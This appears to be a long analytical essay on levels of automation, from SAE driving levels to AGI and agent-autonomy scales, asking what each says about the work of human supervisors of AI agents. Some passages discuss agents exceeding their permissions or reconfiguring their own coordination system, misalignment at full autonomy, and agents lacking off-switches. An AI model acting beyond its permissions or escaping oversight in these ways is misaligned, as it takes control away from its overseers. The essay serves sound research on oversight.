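| Basic Level 3 | Take over within a set time | The system switches off when time runs out, and nobody controls the car |
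| Based on level 5 | Take over; the system will switch off once you have | The system keeps control and brings the car to a safe stop |
| Based on level 6 | Take over within a set time, or refuse | The system switches off when time runs out, and nobody controls the car |
| Based on level 6.5 | Take over now; the system is switching off | Nobody controls the car from that moment |

They scored the designs with utility functions, which assign a value to each possible outcome. The level 5 design came out best, followed by the level 6 design, the basic design and the level 6.5 design. Level 5 did best because it is the only design that keeps the car under control whatever the driver does. Being able to refuse helps a driver who is awake and knows they aren't ready, but not one who is asleep.

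A car that asks the driver for help but carries on if nobody responds does not fit Level 3, because it does not depend on the driver's response. It also did not fit Level 4 as the 2016 edition defined it, because a Level 4 system was supposed to cope without asking for help. It did match the 2014 edition's definition of high automation. Inagaki and Sheridan suggested widening Level 3 to include this design, or adding a level between 3 and 4. Inagaki himself concluded that Level 3 is not worth pursuing.

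The 2021 edition deals with part of this by allowing a Level 4 car to alert its passenger before the motorway ends and to stop safely if the passenger sleeps through the alert, so the best of the four designs now seems to count as Level 4. A Level 3 car may also have a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on if the user doesn't respond, but this is optional and SAE International places it outside the taxonomy. A slow response could therefore have very different consequences in two Level 3 cars, because one might stop in its lane after an unanswered request while another switches off.

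A camera that monitors the driver's attention does not solve the problem either. At Level 2 it can check that the driver's eyes are on the road, but it may not detect a wandering mind. At Level 3 the driver is allowed to look elsewhere, so it is unclear what the camera should flag. If the camera shows that the driver is unfit to take over, the car can either issue a takeover request that will probably fail or handle the situation itself. A car that can always handle the situation itself, however, is not at Level 3.

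A permission prompt works much like the best of these designs, because the agent waits for an answer. Waiting is less safe if the agent has stopped halfway through moving a database. How much time software supervisors have to respond in such cases is a separate question. A more basic problem is that a handover request works only if the system detects that it needs help, so it doesn't protect against defects the system misses.

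### How drivers and carmakers read the levels

Inagaki and Sheridan criticised the definition, while other critics are more concerned with how people interpret it. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews these criticisms, reports the results of a three-hour workshop with seven European experts, and examines news stories, advertisements and owners' manuals. The workshop is too small to show how common any opinion is, so the paper is more useful as a guide to the debate.

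Critics often complain that people read the level numbers as a ranking. SAE International says the numbers are only names and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. It also rules out fractions such as 2.5. Yet some manufacturers advertise "Level 2+" systems, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The plus can make a car sound nearly Level 3, but the driver must still watch the road as carefully as with any Level 2 system, which may be harder with their hands off the wheel.

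Buyers are confused about more than the level numbers. In a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, although no Level 3 car was on sale there at the time. Research has also found that drivers feel less responsible for safety when a system's name contains "auto" instead of "assist". It would be unfair to blame the standard for all of this confusion, because carmakers choose those names, not SAE International. The owners' manuals that Kim and colleagues examined for Level 2 systems also did not mention the levels.

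Specialists also confuse the levels. Kim and colleagues describe lane keeping assistance as Level 1, but J3016 excludes it from the levels because it intervenes only for a moment. A feature that steers continuously to keep the car centred is Level 1, and companies use similar names for both. The driver has to supervise the continuous feature all the time, whereas lane keeping assistance only nudges the wheel occasionally.

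Kim and colleagues also report the criticism that the levels treat automation as simply replacing the driver and leave little room for cooperation. For instance, a driver and a car can steer together, each sensing the other's force through the wheel. The levels record who is supposed to do a job, so they don't describe well a job that both do at once.

### Categories built around the person

Several researchers have proposed starting with the person's job instead of the car's abilities. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, suggests four modes:

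- In driver assistance, a person drives and the car helps.
- In supervised automation, the car does the routine driving while a person watches and remains responsible for safety.
- In autonomous operation, no person is responsible for the driving.
- In vehicle testing, a trained test driver supervises a system that is still under development.

The testing mode solves the problem of the Level 4 prototype by separating test drivers, who need special training and have a harder job, from passengers. Level 3 has no mode of its own. If a Level 3 car can cope when nobody responds to its request to take over, its user can reasonably be treated as free of responsibility. Otherwise, the user is in effect a supervisor and ought to be watching. The four modes therefore require a carmaker to settle the question Inagaki and Sheridan raised.

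Researchers at the MIT AgeLab, including Bobbie Seppelt and Bryan Reimer, also argued for a taxonomy centred on the person, and tested whether better wording would help. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, consumers understood "assistive driving" better than "driver assistance", and the existing names for no automation and full automation were acceptable. But the researchers found no good name for Levels 2, 3 or 4, perhaps because the roles are unfamiliar. Most people know what drivers and passengers do, but few have had to be ready to drive at a few seconds' notice while doing something else.

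BASt, whose levels SAE International originally adopted, now describes three modes to the public: assisted, automated and autonomous. In the automated mode, the car is fully responsible for driving until it signals the driver to take over. Three modes are simpler than six levels, but the automated mode keeps the handover that makes Level 3 difficult.

Others would avoid the middle of the scale. They expect something like the lumberjack effect on the road, with drivers becoming less prepared to take over as cars improve, and least prepared when a car is nearly perfect but still needs a person. They think a carmaker should either keep the driver busy or remove the need for one. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, reached this conclusion after lending cars to its employees. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had filmed people napping, putting on makeup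 and using their phones at up to 56 miles per hour. The company stopped developing features that relied on a driver to take over.

This case is striking, but it is not a controlled experiment, and the takeover studies only partially support the argument. Average takeover times differ by only half a second between Level 2 and Level 3. The argument is stronger if the danger comes from the few people who do not respond at all, whom the averages leave out. Even then, that would not show that every intermediate system is worse than unaided driving, because a system that sometimes fails may also prevent crashes the driver would have had alone. The takeover experiments do not measure whether such a system prevents more crashes than it causes.

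Avoiding the middle levels may also be impractical for AI agents. Many are useful because they do most of a job, though nobody would trust them to finish it unchecked. An organisation that allowed only full manual control or full independence would lose most of its coding agents.

Kim and colleagues propose a less drastic change: describing a system's abilities and operating conditions separately from the person's role and responsibilities, instead of combining them into one number. Experts could use the detailed version, while the public would see a few unnumbered modes such as manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. This would make it possible to describe a highly capable prototype that needs constant supervision, which is simply Level 4 under J3016. But describing the person's role still doesn't measure the demand on them, because "must take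 over when asked" is the same role whether they have four seconds to respond or forty.

### The defence of the standard

SAE International anticipated some of these objections. J3016 is a vocabulary for classifying features, and it "imposes no requirements". An engineer can use it to classify a feature that sometimes relies on a remote user for its fallback as Level 3 rather than Level 4, but not to conclude that the feature is unsafe. Regulators decide what is safe and write their own rules. For example, China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems received formal approval in June 2026.

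This is a good answer to critics who fault the levels for not guaranteeing safety. It also explains why the standard gives no minimum warning time, since that would be a requirement. Policymakers seem to understand the distinction. Experts at Kim and colleagues' workshop said that policymakers use the levels to explain automation to the public, but switch to specific features and requirements when they write regulations.

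The defence is weaker on what people must do. SAE International says that one purpose of the levels is to clarify the driver's role, and that the assigned level tells potential users what role to expect. The levels do this better than the older scales. A driver can learn from the level whether to watch the road, which is the most important thing to know, and who has to act when the system cannot. The level does not specify how quickly the driver must act or what the car will do if nobody responds. A buyer would need both facts from the carmaker to judge whether it is safe to start reading a book.

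## Do AGI levels and capability-based scales describe the supervisor's work?

Several newer scales are based less on who does which part of the job than the driving levels are. Some rank a system by how close it is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Others rank agents by the hardest work they can do unaided. A more capable agent seems to need less watching, so people may be inclined to set supervision by these levels.

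### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

The best-known of these scales comes from *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), which a Google DeepMind team first posted in 2023. The team hoped that levels would help people discuss progress towards AGI more clearly, as the levels of driving automation had done for cars. They rate a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks it does that well.

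| Performance level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
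| 5 Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The ratings in the last column date from September 2023, so they are a historical record. Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks, and how many, a system should have to pass to earn a general rating.

A percentile shows how a system compares with people, but not what its mistakes look like. The grammar checker Grammarly and the image generator DALL-E 2 are both at the Expert level. DALL-E 2 sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, which anyone can spot at a glance. A bad grammatical correction is easy to miss, especially for the people who most need a grammar checker.

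A general system's level is also the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. The language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple code but were rated Emerging overall because they were weaker at most other tasks. Someone supervising a single job needs the rating for that job. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish the full mix of ratings, which would help.

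"Levels of AGI" acknowledges that performance depends partly on the user. DALL-E 2 might reach only the Competent level in practice, because most people could not write prompts that brought out its best work. However, the level does not record the user's skill.

### Autonomy as a style of interaction

Morris and colleagues put autonomy in a second table, with six levels of its own.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Examples | Example risks |
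|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Existing risks |
| 1 Tool | The person controls the task and automates dull parts of it | Checking grammar, translating a sign | De-skilling, disrupted industries |
| 2 Consultant | The AI has a substantive role, but only when a person calls on it | Summarising documents, generating code, choosing most of one's entertainment | Over-trust, radicalisation, manipulation |
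| 3 Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate as equals | Training at chess with an AI | Treating the AI as human, rapid social change |
| 4 Expert | The AI leads, while the person gives guidance or does sub-tasks | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Mass job losses, widespread ennui |
| 5 Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Personal assistants (not yet possible in 2023) | Misalignment, concentration of power |

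In "Levels of AGI", capability "unlocks" levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which one people use. The Consultant level, for instance, becomes likely with an Expert narrow system or an Emerging general one, but nobody has to use either system that way. Even in a fully self-driving car, a learner would still need to drive by hand, and so would a driver in weather its sensors couldn't handle.

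Morris and colleagues use a separate table because they wanted to describe how people and AI work together. Earlier scales, including Sheridan and Verplank's, describe how much control a designer gives up to a computer. Morris and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argued that a highly automated system can still leave a person with a great deal of control. Like Feng and colleagues, they treat autonomy as a choice that does not follow from capability.

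This improves on inferring autonomy from test scores, but the table's examples suggest that a style of interaction doesn't describe the work of supervision.

Level 2 includes summarising documents, generating code and recommending films, which place very different demands on a supervisor. To find out whether a summary omits something important, a person has to read the documents, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A developer can run and test generated code, but finding a silent defect takes programming skill. Anyone can tell immediately if they dislike a recommended film. The more serious risk with recommendations is radicalisation, which can build up over months without any single recommendation looking like an error.

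Level 1 has the same problem on a smaller scale. A fluent writer can judge a suggested correction, but a traveller who needs a machine to translate a sign usually cannot check the translation.

The protein-folding example at Level 4 is also odd because a biologist who gives AlphaFold a sequence and receives a predicted structure has asked the system for one answer, which sounds more like Level 2. Checking the prediction by experiment takes specialist skill and can take far longer than producing it, though it may not be urgent. A reader couldn't infer any of this from the statement that the AI leads the interaction.

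The developer who asks a coding agent to add delivery dates to a shop's order system is also hard to assign to a level. The agent acts only when the developer calls on it, as at Level 2, but then it leads the work, as at Level 4. This is true whether the developer approves each command, watches the log or reads the finished change.

The definition of Level 5 assumes much of what a supervisor would want to find out. Morris and colleagues say Level 5 implies that the system acts as intended without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people. Yet they also list misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what people intended, among the level's risks. The definition and the risk are compatible if Level 5 is a standard an agent must meet before anyone gives it full autonomy. But then the table has no proper place for a flawed agent that someone leaves running overnight,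 which is the agent that most needs supervision. Relying on a system to consult people when it should has the same weakness as relying on a Level 3 car to request a takeover.

The risks column comes closest to describing the supervisor's situation. De-skilling is the loss of ability that Bainbridge worried about, and over-trust is close to complacency. But both are things that may happen to people, and no level specifies what people must do, how much attention they have to pay, what they need to know or how quickly they must respond.

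### Scales adapted from the driving levels

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) stays closer to the driving levels and does mention the person's duties. Its scale has five levels of autonomy above a baseline of none and refers to the "principal", the person or group that directs the agent.

- **A.0, none:** the system can act only as the principal dictates.
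- **A.1, restricted:** the system does one automated task, and the principal directly oversees the others.
- **A.2, partial:** the system does a range of tasks, while the principal stays engaged and ready to take control at any time.
- **A.3, intermediate:** the system does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions.
- **A.4, high:** the system does everything in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them.
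- **A.5, full:** the system does everything without oversight.

The duty at A.2 comes from Level 2 driving, where it makes sense because a car keeps moving while the driver thinks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, but a chatbot does nothing between messages, so its user has nothing to take control of. The user has to check the answers, which requires knowledge of the subject but can take as long as the user likes.

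Two of their other examples share A.3: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as control of a web browser. AlphaGo's human staff start and end games, deal with technical faults and enforce tournament rules, but nobody needs to overrule its moves during a game. A person supervising Claude, however, might have to notice that it is about to submit the wrong form.

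*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the same driving levels but gives supervisors different duties. Its Level 2 example is a robot vacuum cleaner that needs help with new obstacles or after a pause, and its owner can be in another room. At Level 3, a surgical robot stitches a wound and calls the surgeon back if there is unexpected bleeding, so a highly trained person has to be available within moments.

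The four scales use the same numbers for quite different human roles:

| Scale | The person at level 2 | The person at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving levels | Watches the road and corrects errors at once | Can sleep |
| Morris and colleagues | Calls on the AI when it is wanted | Gives guidance or does sub-tasks |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Stays engaged and ready to take control | Oversees the system outside its normal circumstances |
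| Mirsky | Helps when the system gets stuck | Can override the system |

An organisation that writes "Level 2 agents need light supervision" into its policy would have to say whose Level 2 it meant.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for an A.1 agent, while an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. In general, they think more independent agents should have stronger oversight. This reverses the pattern in cars, where the person's work disappears at Level 4. Both positions are reasonable, because a carmaker may call a feature Level 4 only if it is designed to reach safety without help, while a software agent can be rated A.4 without anyone having to show that it meets this standard.

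The proposal is harder to reconcile with another of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's observations, that autonomy can increase only if direction or oversight becomes weaker or less frequent. If a person must watch an A.4 agent continuously, much of the benefit of its independence is lost, and people are bad at continuous watching. They may have automated monitoring in mind, since they refer to "real-time supervisory infrastructure". In that case, the level indicates how much equipment an organisation should install, but not what its staff will have to do.

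Autonomy is one of four properties in their profile of an agent, and two of the others are more informative about supervision. They note that people may find complex goals hard to evaluate, which is relevant to how much skill a supervisor needs. Efficacy, their term for an agent's power to change its surroundings, is relevant to the time margin because it depends partly on whether the environment can be reset.

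Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's categories of environment fit software poorly, though. They cover agents that act in a simulation, through human intermediaries or on physical objects, and a coding agent that empties a live database does none of these. The paper places Claude mainly in the human intermediaries category, while acknowledging that it can act more directly through other programs. It also suggests that speed and reversibility could be added to the measure, which would then cover much of what determines how fast a supervisor has to respond.

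### Autonomy as the hardest task an agent can finish

Another approach measures autonomy from results. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define it as the most complex task an agent can reliably complete without help. They divide the records of agents' work into meaningful steps and count the smallest ones. Editing the look of a document might count as two steps, adjusting the title fonts and switching the colour theme. If SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks with k steps, and H is the success rate the user requires, then

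autonomy = max { k : SR(k) ≥ H }.

An agent that succeeds on 85% of six-step tasks and 60% of longer tasks has an autonomy of 6 when the required success rate, H, is 80%. It would score lower if H were 90%. A strength of the measure is that it makes this dependence on the user's standard explicit. The result can also be tested, unlike a label such as "partial autonomy".

To check the step count, the team had a language model compare the complexity of tasks at adjacent levels. The model rated the higher-level task as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons, so the count is a fair but imperfect guide to complexity. It leaves out how much the steps depend on one another and how much the surroundings change during the work, both of which are hard to estimate from task descriptions. It also doesn't reflect consequences, since "Reset the database" could be a single step whether the database is a test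 copy or the live one.

The formula also scores an agent by the highest level it passes, even if it fails a lower one. This may matter in practice, because Wang and colleagues found that agents had trouble retrieving information and coordinating with others particularly on simpler tasks. A supervisor who watched the agent less closely on everything below its score could miss those failures.

Wang and colleagues say their measure lets users calibrate how much human oversight an agent needs. Their advice for a task that is too complex is to split it into simpler subtasks. Suppose an agent completes a whole job only 70% of the time, but would complete each of five subtasks 95% of the time. If the failures are independent and nobody checks the work in between, all five will succeed in

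0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

of cases, still short of an 80% target. If a person catches and repairs half the errors after each subtask, the figure rises to about 88%. Splitting the job helps most when someone does that checking, and the autonomy score does not show how much effort it takes. Two agents that each fail one task in five have the same score even if one crashes visibly and the other hands over plausible work with a silent defect.

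The score also has more evidence behind it for some occupations than others. Computing and mathematics account for 7.6% of employment in the United States but dominate the 43 benchmarks the team examined. The team estimates that management work is 88% digital, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark examples concern it. A company deciding how far to trust an agent with a manager's work would find little evidence in these benchmarks.

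Defining autonomy as an ability is not unusual. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, describes it as the capacity to operate without external guidance. The survey also reports a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Those users needed to know their own role as well as the agent's abilities, though the study doesn't show that definitions caused their confusion.

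### Why a better agent can be harder to supervise

Morris and colleagues expect that reaching the Expert level of AGI would probably reduce the risk of incorrectly executed tasks. More capable agents are likely to make fewer errors, but a supervisor's work also depends on how hard the remaining errors are to find. A higher level on any of these scales therefore does not necessarily mean easier supervision.

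Suppose an older coding agent makes a mistake in 50 of every 1,000 changes and a newer one in 2. A developer who reviews 20 changes a day would have about one error a day to find with the older agent and one every 25 working days with the newer one. The developer would intervene far less often with the newer agent but would still have to read every change to be sure of catching the errors. At ten minutes per change, that takes more than three hours a day with either agent.

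Few people would keep that up without growing complacent. The remaining errors may also be subtler, because a capable agent can fix the crashes and failed tests that would have drawn attention to a problem.

The number of errors that get through is

missed errors = n × e × (1 − c),

where n is the number of changes, e the agent's error rate and c the supervisor's catch rate. The figures below are invented to show how the three interact.

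| | Older agent | Newer agent | Newer agent, ten times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors made | 50 | 2 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Errors missed | 10 | 1.6 | 16 |

Even with a much less attentive supervisor, fewer of the newer agent's errors get through on the same amount of work. Less checking therefore doesn't by itself make better agents more dangerous. The total number of missed errors rises only if people also give the agent much more work, as in the last column, and harm can rise if they give it work where each mistake does more harm. People are likely to do both, since the point of having a better agent is to delegate more.

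A system's capability can also exceed its supervisor's expertise. An Expert system is defined as performing at least as well as 90% of skilled adults, so most people qualified to check its work would be no better at doing it. They may still be able to check it, because recognising a mistake is often easier than doing the work correctly. For example, a failed test shows a supervisor that code is broken even if they could not have written it. Checking is harder when no such test exists, as with a summary of documents the supervisor has not read.

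Greater capability could make supervision easier in other ways. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help among the abilities a general system needs. If an agent stopped to ask whether a database was live, the developer could watch it much less. But an agent could become better at writing code without becoming equally good at recognising its own uncertainty, so the two abilities need to be measured separately.

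### What the scales were built to do

The five stages that OpenAI shared with its staff in July 2024 are a measure of progress, so it seems unfair to criticise them for not describing a supervisor's work. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them from an internal document that Bloomberg reproduced: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes the stages as a way to follow the company's advance towards AGI.

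The stages include no human role. According to PYMNTS, which relayed Bloomberg's account, an agent at the third stage can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. The user might approve every purchase during those days or see nothing until the end. A company could reasonably use the stages to tell investors how its research is going, but not to decide how to staff supervision.

The defence also covers the performance table of Morris and colleagues, which deliberately rates what a system could do, not how anyone deploys it. The defence is weaker for their autonomy table. They say that considering capability and interaction together will allow more nuanced risk assessments and responsible deployment decisions. They add that the interface, task, situation and user all substantially affect risk, and call for a fuller analysis of the risks at each level. These claims are modest, but they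 concern how systems are used. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go further, saying that levels of autonomy help determine where and when different kinds of oversight are needed, and Wang and colleagues offer their score for calibrating oversight. It is therefore fair to judge these scales by whether they help with supervision.

*Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* makes a better argument for basing levels on capability. It proposes three levels based on what an agent's design allows it to do to the system that coordinates its work, such as rewriting its own configuration. It keeps this separate from the agent's permissions and its actual behaviour. An agent may be able to do far more than anyone has asked of it, like an office worker who uses an administrator's account only for routine tasks. The paper argues that neither permissions nor monitoring can be guaranteed to hold an agent below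 what its design makes possible.

Rating an agent by its capability is sound for an organisation planning against the worst case. If a coding agent could reach the live database when its permissions fail, the organisation needs a backup, even if the agent normally asks before acting. A capability level can help the organisation decide which safeguards must work without a person, but it cannot show whether the person reading the agent's requests will notice the one that names the live database.

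## Do levels based on the user's role do better?

Scales of capability describe the agent but not what its supervisor does. Feng and colleagues instead define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. The developer chooses the level, so the same model with the same tools could work at any of the five. Their definition of a user also includes an AI agent that hands work to another agent, but only the human roles bear on human supervision.

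### One research request at five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single request from a user who wants to know how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate the same computer as the user.

At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code when the user starts working with a dataset. It acts only when the user asks it to or approves its suggestion.

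At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might hand over the reading but keep the data analysis. Both add their findings to a shared document, and the agent reports problems such as an article behind a paywall. The user can rewrite anything the agent produces and take over its work at any point, for instance if it keeps repeating a search or cites papers that don't exist.

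At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent makes the plan and does most of the work, but it asks the user which topics to explore further and whether its references look reliable. The user can pause the agent, comment on its document and ask it to redo a step. They may be unable to take over or edit the work directly, in which case they have to explain what is wrong and let the agent fix it.

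At Level 4 the user is an approver. Before the work starts, they can list the actions that need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent shows its plan without inviting comments and chooses sources and datasets itself. It contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for something consequential. Near the end it proposes a short bullet-pointed report and asks the user to confirm the format, whereas a Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report.

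At Level 5 the user is an observer. The agent delivers a finished report, with code and figures, without asking the user anything. The user can read its activity log, but the only control is an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They suggest these agents might be justified in closed test environments, or for material so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

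Feng and colleagues do not estimate what each role costs the user. The entries below are inferences from the controls in their example.

| Role | Attention | Skill | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Operator | Continuous, but on the research itself | Doing the research | No pressure, because the agent waits |
| 2 Collaborator | Split between the user's own work and the agent's | Doing the research and knowing what the agent does badly | Depends on what the agent is doing when it goes wrong |
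| 3 Consultant | In bursts, when the agent asks | Judging someone else's plan and sources | The agent waits for answers, but the user must interrupt it to raise anything else |
| 4 Approver | A few interruptions | Foreseeing what an action will do, with little context | No pressure over actions that need approval; possibly too late for the rest |
| 5 Observer | None, or unbroken | Recognising trouble from a log | As long as the harm takes to happen |

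The user needs to pay less attention at each step from Level 1 to Level 4, but does not need less skill. An operator who has read the reports knows which figures are unreliable, but an approver who gets a request for a key to an analysis tool must first find out what the agent plans to analyse and where the data came from. A collaborator has to notice invented references while working on a different part of the job, and complacency tends to occur under those conditions.

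The user's role also doesn't determine how fast they must respond. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the five levels for regulated industries, points out that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A collaborator can correct a bad reference at any time before the report goes out, but cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

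Level 5 is the least informative, because an observer may read the log line by line, ready to stop the agent, or may not watch at all. This level covers two of the three ways to supervise the coding agent that adds delivery dates to a shop's order system: watching the log and reviewing only the finished change.

The remaining way, approving every command, has no clear place on the scale. Approval before each action is a Level 1 control, but a Level 1 user also makes the plan, whereas the coding agent makes its own. A Level 4 agent also makes its own plan, but it would ask for approval only of consequential commands.

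### The same names for different jobs

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" also uses role names, but they describe the AI rather than the user. Two of the names appear in both schemes, at different levels.

| Level | What the AI is in DeepMind's scheme | What the user is in Feng and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | Operator |
| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator |
| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant |
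| 4 | Expert | Approver |
| 5 | Agent | Observer |

"Consultant" can mean an AI that a person calls on for help, as in DeepMind's levels, or a user whom the agent calls on. The difference matters if a company requires a subject expert for any agent in "consultant mode". That policy makes sense if the agent will ask the user for expertise. Under DeepMind's meaning, the person may have turned to the AI because they lack expertise, and the company would have to hire someone to check the answers.

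The schemes differ more seriously at the top level. In DeepMind's scheme, Morris and colleagues assume that a Level 5 agent "knows when to consult humans", while Feng and colleagues give the Level 5 user no way to contribute. A coding agent that stops to ask whether a database is live could therefore reach Level 5 in DeepMind's scheme but no higher than Level 4 in Feng and colleagues' scheme. An agent that never asks is at Level 5 for Feng and colleagues, however poor its judgement. The agent that asks needs someone who can be reached and can answer the question, while the agent that never asks needs someone who will notice the problem without being asked.

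Clear names matter because users already find their role confusing. Lassiter and Bent describe a study in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they could not tell how far it would go, a habit the researchers called "prompt gambling". A rival scheme, *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), uses plainer labels for how closely a person is involved. People are "hands-on" at its lowest level and "eyes on" at its third, where agents carry out multi-step tasks under supervision. It is probably clear from "eyes on" that the person watches the agent, but not how long they have to watch or what they need to recognise.

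### What happens when researchers rate real products

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used products. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents' behaviour. Their information runs to the end of 2025, so products may have changed since.

Most products had more than one level. A chat assistant could be at Level 1 in ordinary conversation and anywhere from Level 3 to Level 5 once the user started a "deep research" task. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ranged from Level 2 to Level 4. Platforms for building business agents were at Level 1 or 2 while an employee designed the agent, but the finished agent often ran at Levels 3 to 5, triggered by a new email or database change with nobody present. A person's role can therefore change when they press a button, or while they are doing something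 else. Staufer and colleagues warn that users of chat agents may not anticipate which requests will lead to real-world actions.

The ratings also exposed apparent gaps in the agents' controls. In the original framework even an observer has an off-switch, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, all of which could run autonomously. Some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individually. Ten of the 30 products showed detailed records of the agent's actions. A control may exist without being documented, but a buyer who cannot find the off-switch in the manual has good reason to ask about it. A list of required controls for each role helps buyers know what to ask about, and the capability scales have no such list.

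### Reading the level from an agent's code

Developers may describe their agents too generously, so an outsider needs a way to check the level. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed reading the code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, they scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for making agents, without running any of them. This costs less than running the agents and avoids the risk that an agent does damage during the test.

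They gave each application a low, middle or high score on five attributes. Two concern impact: what actions the agent can take and how far its surroundings confine it. Three concern oversight: whether interactions between agents have a fixed limit, how often the agent consults a person, and how easily someone can see what it is doing. Some scores come directly from settings in the code. For example, AutoGen has a setting for human input with three values:

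- "Always" makes the agent seek input after every step, which counts as low autonomy.
- "Terminate" makes it consult the user about when to stop, which counts as middling.
- "Never" lets it run without consulting anyone, which counts as high.

Seven of the ten applications scored high on this attribute, and eight scored high on the actions they could take. Three researchers scored the applications, and their agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed fairly well about human input (0.65) but much less about how visible the agent's work was (0.47) and what actions it could take (0.30). They found it hard to distinguish logs that help a developer fix bugs from information that helps a user understand what is happening, which a supervisor needs in order to follow the agent.

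Even the clearest setting, "always", can be misleading, because an agent with this setting may carry on after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. It then resembles level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the action goes ahead unless a person stops it in time, yet it receives the lowest autonomy score. Applications made of several agents are even harder to score. In two of the ten applications, one component consulted a person while the components doing the work ran without one. The raters scored one of these high on human input and the other low.

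Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses how users and agents interact, and that judging the human role well would require knowing the intended users' needs and competence. They also leave open whether an agent that asks for approval after several failed searches is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click. The code shows when the agent asks, but a supervisor also needs to know how hard the question will be to answer.

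### Assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues object that code inspection cannot capture the interaction between user and agent. They propose running the agent with a person on standby and finding out how little help it needs. They call this an assisted evaluation, and it has three steps:

1. The evaluator chooses a success threshold, T, and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches T, it is at Level 5.
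2. If it falls short, the evaluator runs it again with a user who does what a Level 4 user would do, such as approving or rejecting actions. If that is not enough, the next round adds Level 3 help, such as advice and preferences. The user becomes more involved each round until the agent reaches T, and keeps a record of what they did.
3. The evaluator compares the record from the successful round with the descriptions of the five roles, and assigns the level that fits.

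An agent at Level 1 would need five rounds, so an evaluator can save time by starting at the level they expect the agent to be at. If the agent succeeds, the evaluator repeats the test with less help, and if it fails, with more.

This would fill a gap in current testing. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) surveyed evaluations of AI for data science and found that most tested either an assistant that follows a person's steps or an agent working entirely alone. Few tested arrangements in between, where people and agents share the work.

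But a high level does not mean that nobody has to check the results. Suppose T is 90% and an agent completes 90 of 100 research requests correctly without help. It is at Level 5, the highest level of autonomy, and ten of its reports are wrong. The evaluator knows which ten because the test has a marking scheme. A user has no marking scheme and must check all 100 reports to be sure of finding them. If failures are independent, the chance that a batch of ten reports contains at least one bad one is

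1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Checking 20 of the 100 at random would find two of the ten on average, even for someone who never misses an error.

Feng and colleagues let T stand for either the share of tasks completed or the accuracy within them. If T means accuracy, the supervisor could be worse off, because every report might be 90% accurate and need its wrong figures corrected.

As with Wang and colleagues' score, the assigned level depends on the success rate the evaluator requires (T). An agent that succeeds on 92% of tasks alone and 97% with approvals is at Level 5 if T is 90% and at Level 4 if T is 95%. Anyone who reports a level from this test should therefore also report T.

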